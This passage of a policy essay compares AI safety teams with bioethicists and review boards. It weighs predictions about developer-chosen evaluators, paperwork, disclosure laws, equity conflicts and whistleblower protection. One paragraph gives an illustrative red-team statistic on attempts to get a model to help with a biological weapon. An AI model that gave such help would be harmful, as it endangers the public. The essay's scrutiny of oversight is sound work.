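Safety teams fit the prediction less well. When Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, it was deciding whether to go ahead yet, and OpenAI and Anthropic staff argue publicly about whether anyone should build superintelligence. Carlsmith supports a properly designed global ban until people know how to build it safely. It is less clear that companies ask their staff this question as part of their jobs. It would be a good sign if a safety team had to state in writing, before training began, whether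 the company should train the model at all. If the team said no even once and the company accepted that, it would be stronger evidence against the prediction than employees' blog posts.

### Paperwork in place of judgement

Review boards at American universities learned to produce records because federal inspectors checked records. The third prediction is that AI safety teams will learn to do the same once regulators start asking for documents. Babb's comparison with banks and equal opportunity offices moderately supports this prediction. It also suggests a limit, since offices that answered to courts developed differently from those that answered to inspectors.

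The AI record is short, but one scientist at a company with routine ethics reviews heard that the findings would make no difference. Akyol says of responsible AI programmes in general that "Questions become metrics." But audits and checklists can catch harms that a busy engineer would miss, so more paperwork doesn't prove that judgement has got worse.

Testing this prediction would require comparing paperwork with decisions over several years. The prediction would look right if safety reports became longer and more alike while safety staff changed or delayed no more releases than before. A company could also record what its safety staff expected before each launch and compare this with what happened. Review boards have no good equivalent to this practice, which would give an AI company a reason to reward accurate judgement as well as complete files.

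### Evaluators the developer chooses

The fourth prediction is that developers will choose and pay their own outside reviewers. The growth of commercial review boards is good evidence that this arrangement can become normal. The Gujarat experiment is a strong reason to expect lenient reports, although nobody has shown that commercial boards protect patients less well than university boards.

AI companies choose their evaluators but do not always pay them. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic asked Eleos AI Research, a Berkeley non-profit that studies whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, to evaluate the welfare of one Claude model. According to Humanists Australia's *Philosophy Matters*, Eleos takes no money from AI companies so that it can criticise them freely.

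Even an unpaid evaluator needs access to the model, and if a critical report would end that access, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient, just as a review board does when it hopes for another fee. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators permanent access, which would help, especially if the companies could not choose who qualified. The most useful sign is whether a company gives access again to an evaluator whose report embarrassed it.

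Developers may pay their evaluators more often as outside evaluation becomes routine. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks developers that sign it to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions, but leaves the developers to find and appoint those evaluators. A pooled fund like the one in Gujarat would avoid this problem, but nobody has set one up for AI.

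### Disclosure before independence

Bioethics journals relied mainly on disclosure, which takes little effort and lets everyone keep their existing relationships. The fifth prediction is that AI companies will likewise have to publish information about their safety work well before anyone makes the people who judge it independent. The 2018 survey of journals' policies is good evidence of this pattern in bioethics.

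California's lawmakers have followed this order closely. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to hire an outside auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it. The law that replaced it in 2025 requires developers to publish safety plans and report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but does not require them to use any.

Some companies created partly independent bodies before any law required disclosure, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This counts against the prediction, although each company designed its own body. The prediction would clearly fail if a government let someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluators while the terms of evaluation contracts were still mostly secret.

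Carlsmith's agreement with Anthropic shows what voluntary openness can leave out. Carlsmith can write freely about AI in general after making clear that the views are personal, but needs approval to publish anything specifically about the work at Anthropic. Although outsiders can read Carlsmith's opinion of the industry, they may not learn whether the company took the advice it received from Carlsmith.

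### How far safety teams differ from bioethicists

Much of a safety team's work is easier to check than ethics advice. If a team makes 10,000 attempts to get a model to help with a biological weapon and 50 succeed, the failure rate on that test is 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4% to 0.7%. A review board waiting for rare injuries can't measure its own performance so precisely. An independent team with access to the model could also repeat the test, as the engineers in Gujarat re-measured pollution.

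This should reduce bias in test results and makes it less likely that paperwork will completely replace judgement. It helps less with the decision that follows. The test doesn't show whether 0.5% is acceptable, and real attackers may try something the testers didn't. A company can also choose which tests to publish. Some AI research is no easier to check than ethics advice, as Eleos found when it interviewed Claude about its welfare, because a model that has learned to sound human will do so whether or not it has experiences.

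Pay, however, gives safety staff a reason to avoid recommendations that would hurt the company. They help build the product, and many own shares in the company. If a researcher owns $2 million in shares and recommends cancelling a model, and the share price falls 10% as a result, the researcher loses $200,000. Ronald Green would have had to work 1,000 days to earn that much at the $200 a day that Nell Boyce reported. Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Others in his position might have stayed until their shares vested.

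Giving the shares to charity does not fully remove the conflict. An Anthropic employee commented on Carlsmith's post that the company matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity. If the company pays the match in shares, an employee who has $2 million in shares and donates half of them sends $4 million in shares to charity. A 10% fall in the price then costs the charities $400,000 and the employee $100,000. An employee who cares a great deal about those charities could have a stronger reason to protect the share price than one who planned to spend the money on a house.

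Carlsmith accepted equity for now, citing its charitable value and personal reasons such as security and family, and promised to reconsider. Another Anthropic employee replied that equity affected their judgement far less than their colleagues, their status and their fear of hurting people's feelings did. That may be true, but the forensic experts also tended to think bias was a problem for people unlike themselves. A third commenter suggested that shared equity could help, because colleagues may take a warning more seriously from someone who would also lose money if the company acted on it.

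Safety researchers have more bargaining power than most bioethicists had, because rival companies want the same rare skills. This should let them object more loudly and win more often. Coxon's resignation also had an effect outside the company. Three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate backed one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). But using bargaining power by leaving has a drawback, since the company loses a critic and the selection effect gets stronger.

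Philosophers have much less of this power. Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026) notes that people with philosophy doctorates still far outnumber the academic jobs for them, and that nobody has good figures on how many philosophers AI companies have hired. A company could probably replace a philosopher more easily than an expert in training large models. The second prediction, about narrow questions, should therefore hold more strongly for ethics staff than for safety staff.

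Some founders say that safety is the reason their company exists, which few drug companies could claim about bioethics. When Google was negotiating to buy DeepMind in 2013, DeepMind's three founders used their bargaining power to insist on an ethics review board within Google. Public Seminar (2024) reports that very few details about the board ever became public, and outsiders still can't tell whether it changed any decisions.

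Safety staff are more likely to get money and a hearing under a sincere founder. But sincerity can also make it harder for the company to stop, because people who believe their company is the most careful one have a moral reason to keep it ahead. Green defended Advanced Cell Technology because he believed in its medical vision, and an employee who believes in a company's safety mission may defend a risky launch for a similar reason. This favours the first prediction, since the company would attract and keep believers without having to buy anyone's opinion.

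### What the law requires

No AI company's safety team has the legal position of an institutional review board. The main AI laws require developers to assess and describe risks, but do not make them wait for an independent body to approve a model.

| Law | Before the work or release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US rules on research with people | A review board must approve the study | The board can suspend the study |
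| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | The largest developers must publish a safety plan, and a report on each new frontier model | They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers must write and publish a safety plan | They must report safety incidents within 72 hours |
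| European Union's AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, in force since August 2025 | Developers must test the model, and assess and reduce serious risks | They must report serious incidents; regulators could impose fines from August 2026 |

These laws make the third and fifth predictions more likely, because they mostly require documents and disclosure. They may also give safety staff some of the power that the Georgia Tech test checks for. A company that must publish a plan and follow it needs people who understand the plan, and a manager who ignores those people now risks a penalty. The two state laws may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

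California's law also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The danger has to involve a catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally.

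This would not have covered much of what happened in 2026. Coxon was not on a safety team, and he addressed the public. Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI concerned his contact with METR, a private organisation that is not among the authorities the law lists. Other laws might protect someone in either position, particularly if the company had broken the law. The European Union's whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but many of the leading developers' safety staff work in the United States or Britain.

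American lawmakers have considered going further. In May 2025, Senator Charles Grassley, who had earlier questioned opioid makers about their payments to outside groups, introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers. The New York City Council's speaker urged AI whistleblowers to testify while the council considered a package of safety bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

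Protecting people who report dangers is only useful if the officials who receive the reports can act on them. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the state's law, but a company that publishes a weak safety plan and follows it may not have broken that law.
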